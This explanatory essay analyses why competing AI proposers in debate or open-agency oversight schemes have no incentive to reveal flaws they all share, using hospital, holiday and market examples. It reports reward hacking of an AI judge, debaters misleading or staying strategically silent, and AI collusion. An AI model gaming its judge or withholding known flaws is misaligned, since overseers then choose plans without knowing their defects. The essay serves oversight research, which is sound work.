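# Flaws shared by all competing AI proposers, and why no rival gains from revealing them

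## How AI proposers compete and what their criticism is meant to find

Several designs for using advanced AI safely rely on competition. Two or more AI systems each propose a plan or an answer and criticise one another's work, and a person or another model reads the exchange and decides. AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot easily check, such as a long proof or a large body of code, and a supervisor who reads only the finished product will miss errors. Researchers call the search for better ways to supervise such systems scalable oversight. A rival system that understands the work and gains from finding fault with it could supply criticism that the supervisor could not produce alone. How much the supervisor learns depends on which faults the rival gains from finding.

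### The open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described the "open agency model", which divides planning and action among separate systems. People state a goal as a prompt to several generative models (systems that produce text or other output on request), and the models return different plans. A varied set of critics compares the plans and helps people select one. Other systems then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Most of the plans go unused, which Drexler treats as routine. He has in mind large undertakings such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. He contrasts the model with an older picture in which one powerful AI agent forms its plans internally, perhaps where nobody can read them, and then carries them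 out itself.

The 2023 text emphasizes diverse proposals and critics more than competition between them. Drexler made the competition explicit in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where generative models compete to produce both proposals and critiques, and people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the whole programme, bases the safety case on a structure in which the roles check one another, so that no single component has to be reliable for the results to be trustworthy.

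That case depends on the critics, and Drexler leaves two things about them open. First, the model describes roles, and he notes that large models of any capability could fill any or all of them. An organisation could therefore fill every role and still have proposers and critics with the same blind spots, unless it takes separate care to make them different. Second, he does not specify what competitors are rewarded for. A critic might be rewarded for every real fault it finds, or only for faults that defeat a rival's plan.

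### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rewards two AI agents, Alice and Bob, for winning a debate before a human judge. Both agents see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Training pushes each agent towards whatever raises its own probability of winning, which lowers the other's. OpenAI's public summary, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the agents to expert witnesses in front of a jury. The jurors could not have done the analysis themselves, but they may be able to tell whose argument is better.

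The proposal depends mainly on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the hoped-for result is that in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for whatever the other has missed. The proposal treats whether this holds for real judges and real models as a question for experiment.

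This design relies mainly on criticism. An agent has to expose only one flaw in its opponent's case, even if the opponent made several arguments, and the debate then follows that line until it reaches a statement the judge can check. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both were honest. They thought this would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward rule, and two agents could collect the joint reward by telling lies that agree with each other. The judge gets correct answers only if each agent points out the flaws in the other's arguments, and to have a reason to do that, each must gain when the other loses.

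The paper is less definite about what the judge compares. Under its sample instruction, the agent that said the most useful true thing wins, so the judge compares statements. In its running example, a choice between Alaska and Bali for a holiday, the judge ranks the destinations. This matters because an agent that pointed out a defect common to both destinations might win under the sample instruction, but a judge who only ranks destinations would have no reason to favour it.

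In a deliberately simple first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, and the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images when the agents chose them.

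Researchers have since applied debate to language models, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of such games, counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model to play both sides of a debate over mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) The model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If Alice's share of the votes was *r*, she received a reward of *r* and Bob received 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

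Without Bob, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is the reward hacking in the title. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, but peak accuracy on fresh problems was only slightly higher, at about 74.7% compared with 72.6%. In early trials without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so Bob's grew longer and longer until he won on almost every problem.

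Results with human judges are also encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Results were mixed when weaker language models judged, and some became less accurate.

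In the digit game and in the study by Carro and colleagues, one side defends a truth and the other a falsehood, so there is always a contrast to find. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained has no solution of its own to protect, so it gains from any error it can demonstrate to the judge. These three experiments are good evidence that rivalry can expose a fault on one side, but none of them has two rivals defending plans with the same fault.

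### A hospital moves its records

A hospital wants to move its patient records from an old database to a new system and asks two AI systems for a plan. Plan A moves everything in one weekend. Plan B moves one ward at a time over six weeks. Both plans copy only the standard fields of each record, so both would lose the allergy warnings that nurses have typed into a general notes box. Each AI system then criticises the other's plan. The terms below mean the same in every setting, with or without AI.

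| Term | Meaning | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | An AI system that submits a plan and earns reward when the judge chooses it | The system that wrote plan A |
| Judge | The person or model that reads the plans and the criticism and decides | The hospital's head of IT |
| Relative ranking | A decision that depends only on how the plans compare with each other | A scores 7 and B scores 5, so A wins; take 3 points off each and A still wins |
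| Forced choice | A rule under which the judge must pick one of the submitted plans | The head of IT has to sign either A or B by Friday |
| Zero-sum | Said of rewards that always add up to the same total, so that one side's gain is the other's loss | The winning proposer gets 1 point and the loser 0, however good or bad the plans are |
| Base model | The pretrained model from which developers may make several proposers by further training or prompting | Both proposers are one language model with different instructions |
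| Shared flaw | A defect present to the same degree in every plan before the judge | Both plans lose the allergy warnings |
| Differentiating flaw | A defect that some plans have and others lack, or have to a lesser degree | Plan A leaves the emergency department without records for nine hours; plan B does not |

Strictly speaking, rewards are zero-sum if they add up to zero and constant-sum if they add up to any other fixed total. Kenton and colleagues use rewards that add up to one, and they point out that the difference doesn't affect the equilibria.

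A flaw is shared only if it affects all the competing proposals to the same degree. If plan A lost the allergy warnings of every ward and plan B lost those of only two, the loss would be a differentiating flaw, and plan B's proposer would benefit from pointing it out.

For an AI proposer, to "gain" means to earn more reward. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. A proposer has no reason to mention something if mentioning it earns no extra reward, because training then doesn't encourage it. The proposer may still mention it out of habits it picked up elsewhere, for instance from earlier training to be helpful and frank.

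### The claim, and three questions to ask of it

The claim examined here is that a proposer rewarded for beating its rivals gains by naming a flaw that is worse in a rival's plan than in its own. Naming a flaw that every plan has to the same degree doesn't change the ranking, so no proposer gains from it. If so, the judge can hear vigorous and accurate criticism from every side and still choose a plan without learning of its worst defect.

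At the hospital, plan B's proposer will point out that plan A leaves the hospital without records for nine hours. Plan A's proposer will reply that plan B runs two systems side by side for six weeks, which will leave doctors unsure which one is current. Both points are true and useful to the head of IT, who will sign one of the plans based on them, but both plans lose the allergy warnings.

The argument assumes that the proposers are the only critics, that the flaw is exactly equal across the plans, and that the judge cares only about the order in which the plans finish. These are strong assumptions, and real contests depart from all of them to some extent. Firms that sell to the same customers or bid for the same public contract are in a similar position to the two proposers, and the departures are easier to observe there than in AI systems that few people have yet built. In any such contest,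 three questions help locate where disclosure of a shared flaw is blocked.

1. Could any party see the flaw? If both proposers come from one base model, and that model has no information about the hospital's notes box, neither can report the problem whatever the reward. Models from different developers may not help as much as one would expect, since language models often make correlated errors, mistakes on the same items more often than independent models would.

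2. Did any party gain by naming it? Plan B's proposer may have all the information it needs about the notes box and still earn nothing by raising it. A nurse who has to work with the new records is differently placed, and so is an auditor who receives a fee for each defect that the hospital confirms.

3. Could the decision act on it once somebody had named it? Under a forced choice the head of IT can learn about the allergy warnings on Thursday and must sign A or B on Friday all the same. With a reject-all option, the right to choose neither plan, the hospital could keep its old database for now or ask for new plans.

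The right repair depends on the answers to these questions. If nobody could see the flaw, the hospital needs other models or better information, and a new reward rule will not help. If somebody saw it and stayed silent, the hospital should examine the reward rule. If the head of IT heard about it and signed anyway because the rules required a signature, more criticism would not have changed the outcome.

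### Silence without collusion

AI proposers' silence about flaws they share may look like collusion, which is what people usually worry about with groups of AI systems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes collusion as requiring the systems to cooperate towards a shared and improper goal. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he writes that collusion is easier when there are few participants, when they are similar and share histories and objectives, when they communicate freely, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others do. To prevent it, he recommends using many varied systems in opposing roles, with narrow channels between them and decisions that each stand alone.

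Suppose the hospital takes most of this advice. Its two proposers never exchange messages, they meet only once, and each earns reward only when the other loses. Collusion is now very difficult, but the allergy warnings still go unmentioned because neither proposer has anything to gain from raising them. Each stays silent independently, so there is no agreement for an investigator to uncover or a defector to break. Drexler argues that any one of several critics might disrupt a deception, but he relies on conspiracies being fragile when one member can gain by exposing them, and a proposer gains nothing by exposing a flaw it shares with its rival.

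Critics of Drexler's approach doubt that designing sufficiently capable systems as rivals would be enough to keep them divided. The claim about shared flaws does not depend on whether the critics are right, because it assumes only that proposers pursue their own reward.

Two of Drexler's measures can help expose flaws that every plan shares, which no proposer gains from revealing. Proposers with different histories are less likely to all write the same defect into their plans, and if one plan lacks the defect, its proposer gains by pointing it out in the others. Auditors who have submitted no plan can also reveal shared flaws, provided their reward does not depend on which plan wins. Increasing the rivalry among proposers neither makes shared defects less likely nor supplies such auditors.

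## Two holiday plans with the same flaw

Irving and colleagues illustrate their debate game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

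Every objection in the exchange is a differentiating flaw. The cold counts against Alaska, and the late passport counts only against Bali, because an American traveller can reach Alaska without a passport. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, retold the story on the podcast AXRP (2021) and added another difference between the plans, the price of flights. In her version, the debater whose plan needs the passport adds that faster passport service still costs less than the more expensive flight to the rival destination.

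Now add a flaw that the original example lacks: both trips fall in the week of an exam that the traveller cannot miss.

### The scores with and without the exam

Suppose that after the exchange about passports the judge gives Alaska 7 points and Bali 6, on a scale where staying at home is worth 0. Missing the exam would take 8 points off either trip. Suppose also that forecasters expect rain in Alaska all week, which would take 2 points off that trip. The judge doesn't know about either problem until a debater mentions it.

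| What the judge has heard | Alaska | Bali | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 7 | 6 | Alaska wins by 1 |
| The exam | −1 | −2 | Alaska wins by 1 |
| The rain | 5 | 6 | Bali wins by 1 |

The exam makes both trips worse than staying at home, but Alaska still beats Bali by 1. The rain is a much smaller problem, but it makes Bali the winner. Bob earns reward only if Bali wins, so he should talk about the rain. Alice is already ahead and gains nothing by mentioning either problem.

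If a flaw lowers Alaska's score by *x* points and Bali's by *y*, naming it changes Alaska's lead by *y* − *x*. When *x* and *y* are equal, the lead stays the same, however large they are. When they are nearly equal, the incentive to name the flaw is small. Suppose the Bali trip lasted a day longer, so the traveller would also miss a minor test worth 1 point. The missed exams would then lower Bali's score by 9 points and Alaska's by 8. Alice would gain as much by mentioning them as by raising any other 1-point objection to Bali, and the judge would learn of a problem that lowers both scores by at least 8 points.

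This cancellation argument assumes a forced choice between the two plans. BlueDot Impact's introductory article *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* describes debate similarly. A user asks two models for competing business growth strategies, lets them argue, and picks the plan from the model that argues more convincingly. This user will carry out one of the plans even if both would ruin the business. The rewards change if the user can also reject both plans.

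The argument also assumes that the judge subtracts the same penalty for the exam from both scores. A real judge might find the news so disturbing that the comparison of beaches and glaciers no longer counts for much, and choose almost at random. That would help Bob, who was about to lose. Irving and colleagues expect that when only winning counts, a losing debater may try anything that could upset the result, just as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight that worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning. They note that this could lead the debater to search for subtle and important arguments, or to mislead. They suggest letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of it. If Alice's score is proportional to Alaska's lead, random disturbance that leaves the average lead unchanged gains Bob nothing on average. A losing debater may therefore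 sometimes gain from revealing a shared flaw, but not reliably, and this change to the scoring largely removes the incentive.

### The cost of speaking

If Bob loses nothing by speaking, his reward is the same whether he mentions the exam or not, so something other than the reward for winning will decide what he does. That may be a habit of frankness, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a worse possibility. A reward for winning does not determine how a debater should build a winning argument, so a debater may do well at the task while choosing what to reveal in order to pursue some other aim. Adding a reward for accurate reporting may not solve this, because the gain from the other aim can offset that reward.

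In practice, speaking does have a downside, because debates have length limits. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019, under rules that eventually allowed each debater 250 characters for all the objections in a round. If Bob has room for one more objection, he wins by using it on the rain and loses by using it on the exam. Even if he has nothing better to say, keeping quiet about the exam is strictly better if the judge marks him down for each extra sentence, however slightly.

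The rules of debate can further discourage a debater from revealing a shared flaw. In the game of Irving and colleagues, a debater who switches to another line of argument admits defeat. Once Alice has raised the passport problem, Bob has to answer her. If he says "You have an exam that week" instead, he loses the debate, although he has told the traveller the most important fact about both trips.

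This affects what the judge can infer from silence. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, the judge should sometimes assume that there is no obvious objection to the remaining claims that the judge would probably accept. That was a fair inference in their debates, where one debater always defended the right answer and could only gain by attacking the wrong one. With two holiday plans, the judge can infer at most that neither debater has found another objection that would help its own side. The judge could infer more from the silence of the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, because it was instructed to report the single error that proves an answer wrong, or to confirm that it had found none. A critic with similar instructions for the Alaska trip would have good reason to report the exam.

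### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a mathematical model, feature debate, in which a flaw can be partly shared. The question's true answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a list of facts about the world, called features. Both debaters know all the features, but the judge knows only how likely each combination of them is. The game has four steps.

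1. The debaters state their answers, *a1* and *a2*, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, in an order chosen at random, until each has revealed *N* of them.
3. The judge works out *f*, the expected value of the true answer given the features revealed.
4. Debater 1 receives |*f* − *a2*| − |*f* − *a1*|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that.

A debater therefore earns reward when its answer is closer to the judge's final estimate than its rival's is. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that the rival would point out a false claim about a feature and the judge could check it.

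Suppose the question is how likely the traveller is to go through with a booking. The true answer is 0.2, because of the exam. Debater 1 says 0.8 and debater 2 says 0.7, so both answers are far too high, though debater 2's is slightly closer.

| Judge's final estimate *f* | Reward of debater 1 | Reward of debater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
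| 0.2 (the truth) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

If the judge starts at 0.8, debater 2 gains 0.2 by lowering the estimate to 0.7, perhaps by revealing a backlog at the passport office. It gains nothing by lowering the estimate further to 0.2, because each step below 0.7 adds the same amount to the estimate's distance from both answers, and the changes cancel as they did in the holiday scores. Debater 1 never wants the estimate to fall. Debater 2 therefore has a reason to expose their shared error only as far as it needs to win. In the basic model the judge then adopts the winner's answer, 0.7, which is 0.5 away from the truth. If both debaters had said 0.8, both would earn zero whatever the judge believed.

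The judge can still learn about the exam in this model in two cases. If debater 2 knows of no backlog, and the exam is the only fact that would lower the estimate, it will reveal the exam to gain its 0.2. Because it cannot reveal only part of that fact, the judge's own estimate will then fall all the way to the truth. Debater 2 may also reveal the exam as a margin of safety if debater 1 still has arguments that could push the estimate back up, since only the final estimate counts. Both cases depend on which other facts are available, so a judge cannot count on either.

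Kovařík and Carey also show how debaters can use up a judge's patience. One debater reveals an unlikely problem, the judge's estimate drops sharply, and the other has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely solution. The passport and the expedited service are one such pair. After that exchange, the judge's view of Bali is about the same as before, but less of the debate is left for everything else.

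### A rival plan without the flaw

The cancellation argument assumes the two plans are fixed. A strong objection is that a proposer that knows about the exam can submit a different plan. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska in the exam week, and Bob proposes Alaska a week later instead of Bali. Flights cost more then, so his plan scores 6. If nobody mentions the exam, Alice wins by 7 to 6. If Bob mentions it, her plan drops to −1 and he wins by 7 points. The exam is now a differentiating flaw, and Bob is unlikely to win unless he mentions it.

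Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of competition. Alice can win only by opening with the best destination, because Bob can beat any other by naming a better one. If she expects Bob to know about the exam, she will open with a trip that falls after it. The judge may then never hear of the exam, but doesn't need to, because neither plan clashes with it.

The same thing happens in feature debate. Suppose debater 1 still says 0.8, but debater 2 now says 0.2 instead of 0.7. Debater 2 then has every reason to reveal the exam, because this brings the judge's estimate down to 0.2, where debater 2 receives 0.6. If it had answered 0.7, repeating most of debater 1's error, it could have received at most 0.1.

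Kovařík and Carey prove a general version of this. If one debater always pushes the judge's estimate up, the other always pushes it down, and both argue as well as possible, the judge's final estimate may depend on who speaks last. This gives two values, one for each last speaker. In Lemma 8, they show that the best answers to submit are exactly those between these two values, inclusive. In Proposition 9, they show that the true answer is the only best one if each debater may reveal at least as many features as the question depends on. Either debater could then reveal every relevant fact without the other's help, so both values equal the truth, and a debater can only lose by submitting anything else.

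More recent theory gives a stronger guarantee of honesty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a protocol in which following the rules honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for each player whatever the other does. In an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, the guarantee depended on the second debater finding a winning response to whatever dishonest strategy the first had chosen.

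This reply shows that cancellation alone does not make a shared flaw permanent. Competition should remove the flaw if some proposer can find a plan without it and the judge can come to see the difference. The reply still fails in at least four situations.

### When the repair fails

**No proposer can produce or recognise a plan without the flaw.** If neither proposer has seen the traveller's calendar, neither will plan around the exam or mention it. Shared blind spots like this are more likely when both debaters are copies of one model, which is a common recommendation for debate. Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other could not refute. Barnes also told AXRP that the two debaters should probably be copies of one model.

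Some flaws may be too hard for any available debater to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, discusses "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, the judge had to treat a long argument as correct if the honest debater couldn't say where it was wrong, even if the debater knew it contained a flaw. Prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability, aims to make such arguments a losing strategy. However, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that any protocol that can use human judgments only as a black box needs a minimum number of queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed sub-claim.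 The paper's own protocol already matches that minimum.

A proposer may also be capable of a better plan but never try it in training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so if both proposers always suggest trips in the exam week, neither is ever rewarded for suggesting one after it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists guarantees about exploration among the key assumptions for debate.

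**Fixing the flaw loses more points on other criteria than it gains.** Suppose flights after the exam are so expensive that waiting a week takes 9 points off the Alaska trip. The later trip then scores −2. The trip in exam week scores −1 and wins, even after the judge has heard about the exam and taken it fully into account. The judge has correctly chosen the better trip, but both scores are negative, so the traveller should have stayed at home. A proposer that foresees this has no reason to submit the later trip, so both plans will again clash with the exam and nobody will mention it.

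Even when the repair is well worth making, it can lose if the judge undervalues it. Suppose waiting lowers a plan's value by 4 points and a missed exam lowers it by 8, but the judge deducts only 3 for the exam. The judge then scores the trip in exam week at 4 and the later trip at 3, when their true scores are −1 and 3. Sellers have a similar problem when their customers undervalue an improvement.

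**The judge cannot confirm the flaw.** Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a more complex argument than the other. Suppose the traveller would lose a degree by taking the trip, but only because four facts are all true: the exam falls in that week, there is no resit, missing it means failing the course, and the degree requires the course. Debater 1 says truthfully that the traveller would lose the degree (answer 1), and debater 2 says the traveller would not (answer 0). The judge gives each of the four facts a probability of ½, and each debater may reveal two features of the situation. Debater 1 reveals two of the four facts, and debater 2 reveals irrelevant features. Two facts remain unconfirmed, so the judge's estimate ends at ¼. Debater 1 receives ¼ − ¾ = −½, and the false answer wins. With four arguments each, debater 1 could prove all four facts and would receive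 1. Their Proposition 10 shows that if the question depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Debates run by Barnes and colleagues suggest that human judges often have this difficulty. The debaters argued about short but tricky physics problems, and one of them always defended the right answer. In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them or steer attention elsewhere. The debates did not work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A proposer that expects such a judge has less reason to give up points elsewhere to remove a flaw it may be unable to show the judge.

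*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a gloomier result than Kovařík and Carey because it drops the assumption that the debaters' claims are true. It treats debate as cheap talk, in which debaters can say anything, true or false, without a direct penalty. Whatever the judge does, the game then has an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing about the right answer, so competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge will do better than by ignoring the debate. This is a worst case, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers have found debates that do inform the judge. It proposes having both debaters work towards informing the judge, which would give them a reason to mention the exam. But the ideal reward depends on how much a message reveals about the correct answer, which a supervisor usually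 doesn't know. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues approximated the idea mainly through instructions to the models.

**The rules fix the plans before criticism starts.** Bob may think of the exam only while he is criticising Alaska, when it is too late to change his own plan. Irving and colleagues deliberately rule out such changes. If Alice answers the case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose. The same applies in experiments such as Carro and colleagues', where the instructions forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statements.

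Such rules make it harder for a dishonest debater to win. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game. However, these rules also stop an honest debater from improving its plan.

Repeated training makes this less of a problem. A proposer that loses with a trip in exam week can propose a later one in the next debate, and over many debates both proposers may learn to check the calendar first. This requires at least one of them to try a later trip and the judge to reward it. In a single decision between two submitted plans, neither proposer can offer a better one.

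## Hotel fees and cigarettes: when competing sellers expose a common flaw

Firms that sell to the public can change their offers at any time. If every hotel in a town overcharges for parking, one of them can drop the charge and advertise the fact. A flaw shared by competing sellers should therefore disappear faster than one shared by two plans that the rules have fixed. The economist Carl Shapiro made a similar argument in 1995 about equipment that needs expensive supplies after purchase. A manufacturer could tell buyers about the later costs, offer a lower total price and take its rivals' customers.

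Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed that this can fail even when many firms compete and advertising is free. They call a feature of a product "shrouded" if the firm hides it even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Printer makers, for example, advertise cheap printers and say little about the price of ink. In a study the paper cites, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

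### The $80 hotel room

In their main example, a room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests choose a hotel by its room rate and don't think about extras such as parking, telephone calls and room service, but each guest ends up spending $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing to provide, so competition pushes the room rate down to $80, where Hilton breaks even. A second chain, Transparent, charges $100 for a room, gives the extras away, and warns all guests about the charges at Hilton.

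A guest who has heard the warning can avoid most of the charges by bringing a mobile phone, or by taking taxis instead of renting a car that she would have to park. Suppose she would pay $10 to avoid this trouble.

| Guest | What the stay costs her | What the hotel earns |
|---|---|---|
| At Hilton, unaware of the charges | $80 + $20 = $100 | $0 |
| At Hilton, aware of the charges | $80 + $10 = $90 | −$20 |
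| At Transparent | $100 | $0 |

The informed guest stays at Hilton. To win her, Transparent would have to charge less than $90 for a room that costs $100 to supply. Its campaign saves each informed guest $10 and costs Hilton $20, but brings Transparent no customers. Correcting a customer's mistake makes that customer less profitable, so no firm wants to do it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing." Hilton can't get rid of its informed guests either, because any change that drove them away would also drive away the guests who pay for the extras.

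Unlike the debater whose holiday plan avoided the exam, Transparent gains nothing by naming a flaw that its own offer lacks, because guests who learn about the flaw can work around it and keep the cheaper offer. The same could happen at the hospital if a third proposer offered a more expensive plan that preserved the allergy warnings, and explained why the other two plans would lose them. The head of IT might sign plan A anyway and have the nurses copy the warnings out by hand. The hospital would benefit from the information, but the proposer that supplied it would lose the sale.

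### Guests who do not think about parking

The example works only if enough guests overlook the extras, because their spending pays for the discount on the room. Suppose a share *m* of guests overlook the extras and the rest are informed and avoid them. Hilton earns an average of 20*m* dollars per guest from extras, so it breaks even at a room rate of 100 − 20*m*. An informed guest also spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, which brings the total cost of her stay to 110 − 20*m*. This is less than Transparent's $100 only if *m* is greater than ½.

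If three-quarters of guests overlook the extras, an informed guest stays at Hilton, where she pays $85 and goes to $10 of trouble to avoid them. If only a quarter do, her stay at Hilton costs $105, including the trouble, and Transparent can attract her. In general, Gabaix and Laibson find that firms can stay silent about the extras when the share of unaware customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price a firm can charge for them. Here that threshold is 10/20, or one half. Below it, the hotels publish the price of the extras and cut it to $10, at which no guest gains by avoiding them.

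If all guests were fully rational, the hotels would disclose their charges. A rational guest who sees no price for parking assumes the worst, so any hotel that charges less than that gains by publishing its price. The guest then expects even higher charges from the hotels that haven't published, which gives the next cheapest a reason to publish too. If every hotel charged the full $20, none would gain by publishing, but a rational guest would assume $20 anyway.

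This reasoning only helps a guest who knows that parking might cost something. A head of IT who has never heard of the notes box can't conclude anything from the proposers' silence about it. He may suspect that every plan has some hidden defect, but that suspicion lowers his opinion of both plans equally and doesn't tell him what to ask.

Gabaix and Laibson support their theory with observations but do not test it. In a British survey they cite, about half of respondents did not know what their own bank charged for common services. They point out that people may also be unaware of such charges because the information is hard to find, even if nobody is hiding it. More direct evidence about buyers comes from an experiment in which MBA students avoided mutual funds with high fees only when the researchers showed them the fees explicitly. There is also evidence that bank customers learn to avoid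 add-on fees over time, so a particular charge may not stay hidden forever.

### Buyers who may walk away

Every guest in the hotel example books a room somewhere. But some real customers would buy nothing if they knew the full cost, such as people who pay $50 for a printer without realising that running it will cost at least ten times as much. Gabaix and Laibson mention this briefly as a further reason for firms to stay silent. *The Market for Deceptive Products* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2012) makes it central to its model.

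In the model, *N* firms sell the same product. Each sets an up-front price that every buyer sees and a hidden fee that buyers ignore unless some firm reveals it. Any firm can reveal it for free, and once one does, buyers know every firm's fee. No firm can set its up-front price below a certain floor. A bank that paid large sums for opening an account, for instance, would attract people who took the money and never used the account.

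Suppose the product costs 12 to make, the floor on the up-front price is 6, and the highest possible hidden fee is 8. While the fee is hidden, competition drives the up-front price down to 6 and each firm charges the full fee of 8. Each buyer therefore pays 14, which is 2 more than the cost. If we count all the buyers as 1 and the *N* firms share them equally, each firm earns 2/*N*. Without the floor, competition would push the up-front price down to 4 and no firm would make a profit.

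A firm that reveals the fees can win the whole market with a lower total price, but once buyers know about the fees, they will pay no more than the product is worth to them.

| Worth of the product to buyers | Each firm's profit if all stay silent | Most that one firm can earn by speaking | When a firm gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2/*N* | Just under 2 | Whenever it has a rival |
| 13 | 2/*N* | 1 | When *N* is greater than 2 |
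| 10 | 2/*N* | 0 | Never |

If the product is worth 15, it is still worth buying at 14. A firm can reveal the fees, charge slightly less than 14 and take all its rivals' customers. If the product is worth 13, buyers lose 1 on each purchase without knowing it. An honest firm could charge 13 and earn 1 on the whole market, which is more than 2/*N* if there are at least three firms. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in such a market firms reveal the fees, buyers pay 12 and profits fall to zero.

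If the product is worth only 10, an informed buyer won't pay a price that covers its cost. An honest firm would lose 2 on every sale, so disclosure would end all profitable sales. A hundred firms would earn only 0.02 each by staying silent, but none could earn more by disclosing the fees. If a firm has already revealed the fees, the others gain nothing by hiding theirs, so disclosure is also an equilibrium. But if disclosure costs even a tiny amount, silence is the only equilibrium.

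A better product elsewhere in the market can give firms another reason not to reveal hidden fees. In the earlier example, a hundred firms sell a product worth 13. If a plain product worth 10 is also available at its cost of 8, with no hidden fee, unaware buyers ignore it because they believe they are getting something worth 13 for 6. Informed buyers would gain 2 by choosing the plain product, so a firm that revealed the fees would have to cut its total price to 11 to keep them, which is less than its cost. All hundred firms therefore stay silent, although any of them would have revealed the fees if the plain product did not exist. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that many expensive managed funds remain profitable for this reason, because investors who understood the fees would move to index funds.

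Firms can even gain by helping a rival acquire the flaw. Suppose there are two firms, the product is worth 13, and one firm knows how to charge a hidden fee of only 7. That firm earns ½ by staying silent and could earn 1 by speaking. If its rival teaches it to charge 8, it earns 1 by staying silent and no longer gains by speaking. Heidhues and colleagues later split the 2012 paper into *Exploitative Innovation*, which covers such innovations, and *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017), which covers the results on wasteful products.

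By analogy, proposers have the least reason to name a flaw that should lead the judge to reject every plan. If the flaw is practical to repair, one of them can submit a repaired plan and win. If knowing about the flaw would leave the judge with no plan worth carrying out, naming it removes every proposer's chance of being chosen. The analogy is loose, since proposers don't set prices or divide many buyers among themselves. If the judge must choose a plan, the shared flaw doesn't affect which one wins. If the judge may reject them all, the incentive to name the flaw depends largely on what a proposer earns when that happens.

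### Cigarette makers who advertised the danger

Heidhues and colleagues note that the hidden fee in their model could equally be a harm to the buyer's health. Cigarettes look like a clear example, since all brands were dangerous and all the makers wanted people to smoke. Many writers on regulation concluded that no maker would ever warn smokers, or even contradict a rival's false claim that smoking was safe, because that would mean admitting its own brand was dangerous too. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, argued that this view is almost entirely wrong. He was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that regulates advertising, and he was criticizing much of what the agency had done.

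For decades before 1950, cigarette makers had advertised their brands as easier on the throat than others, which constantly reminded smokers that cigarettes made them cough. Studies published in 1950 and 1952 found that people with lung cancer were disproportionately smokers. In 1953 researchers showed that tar from cigarette smoke could cause cancer in laboratory animals. Popular magazines reported these findings.

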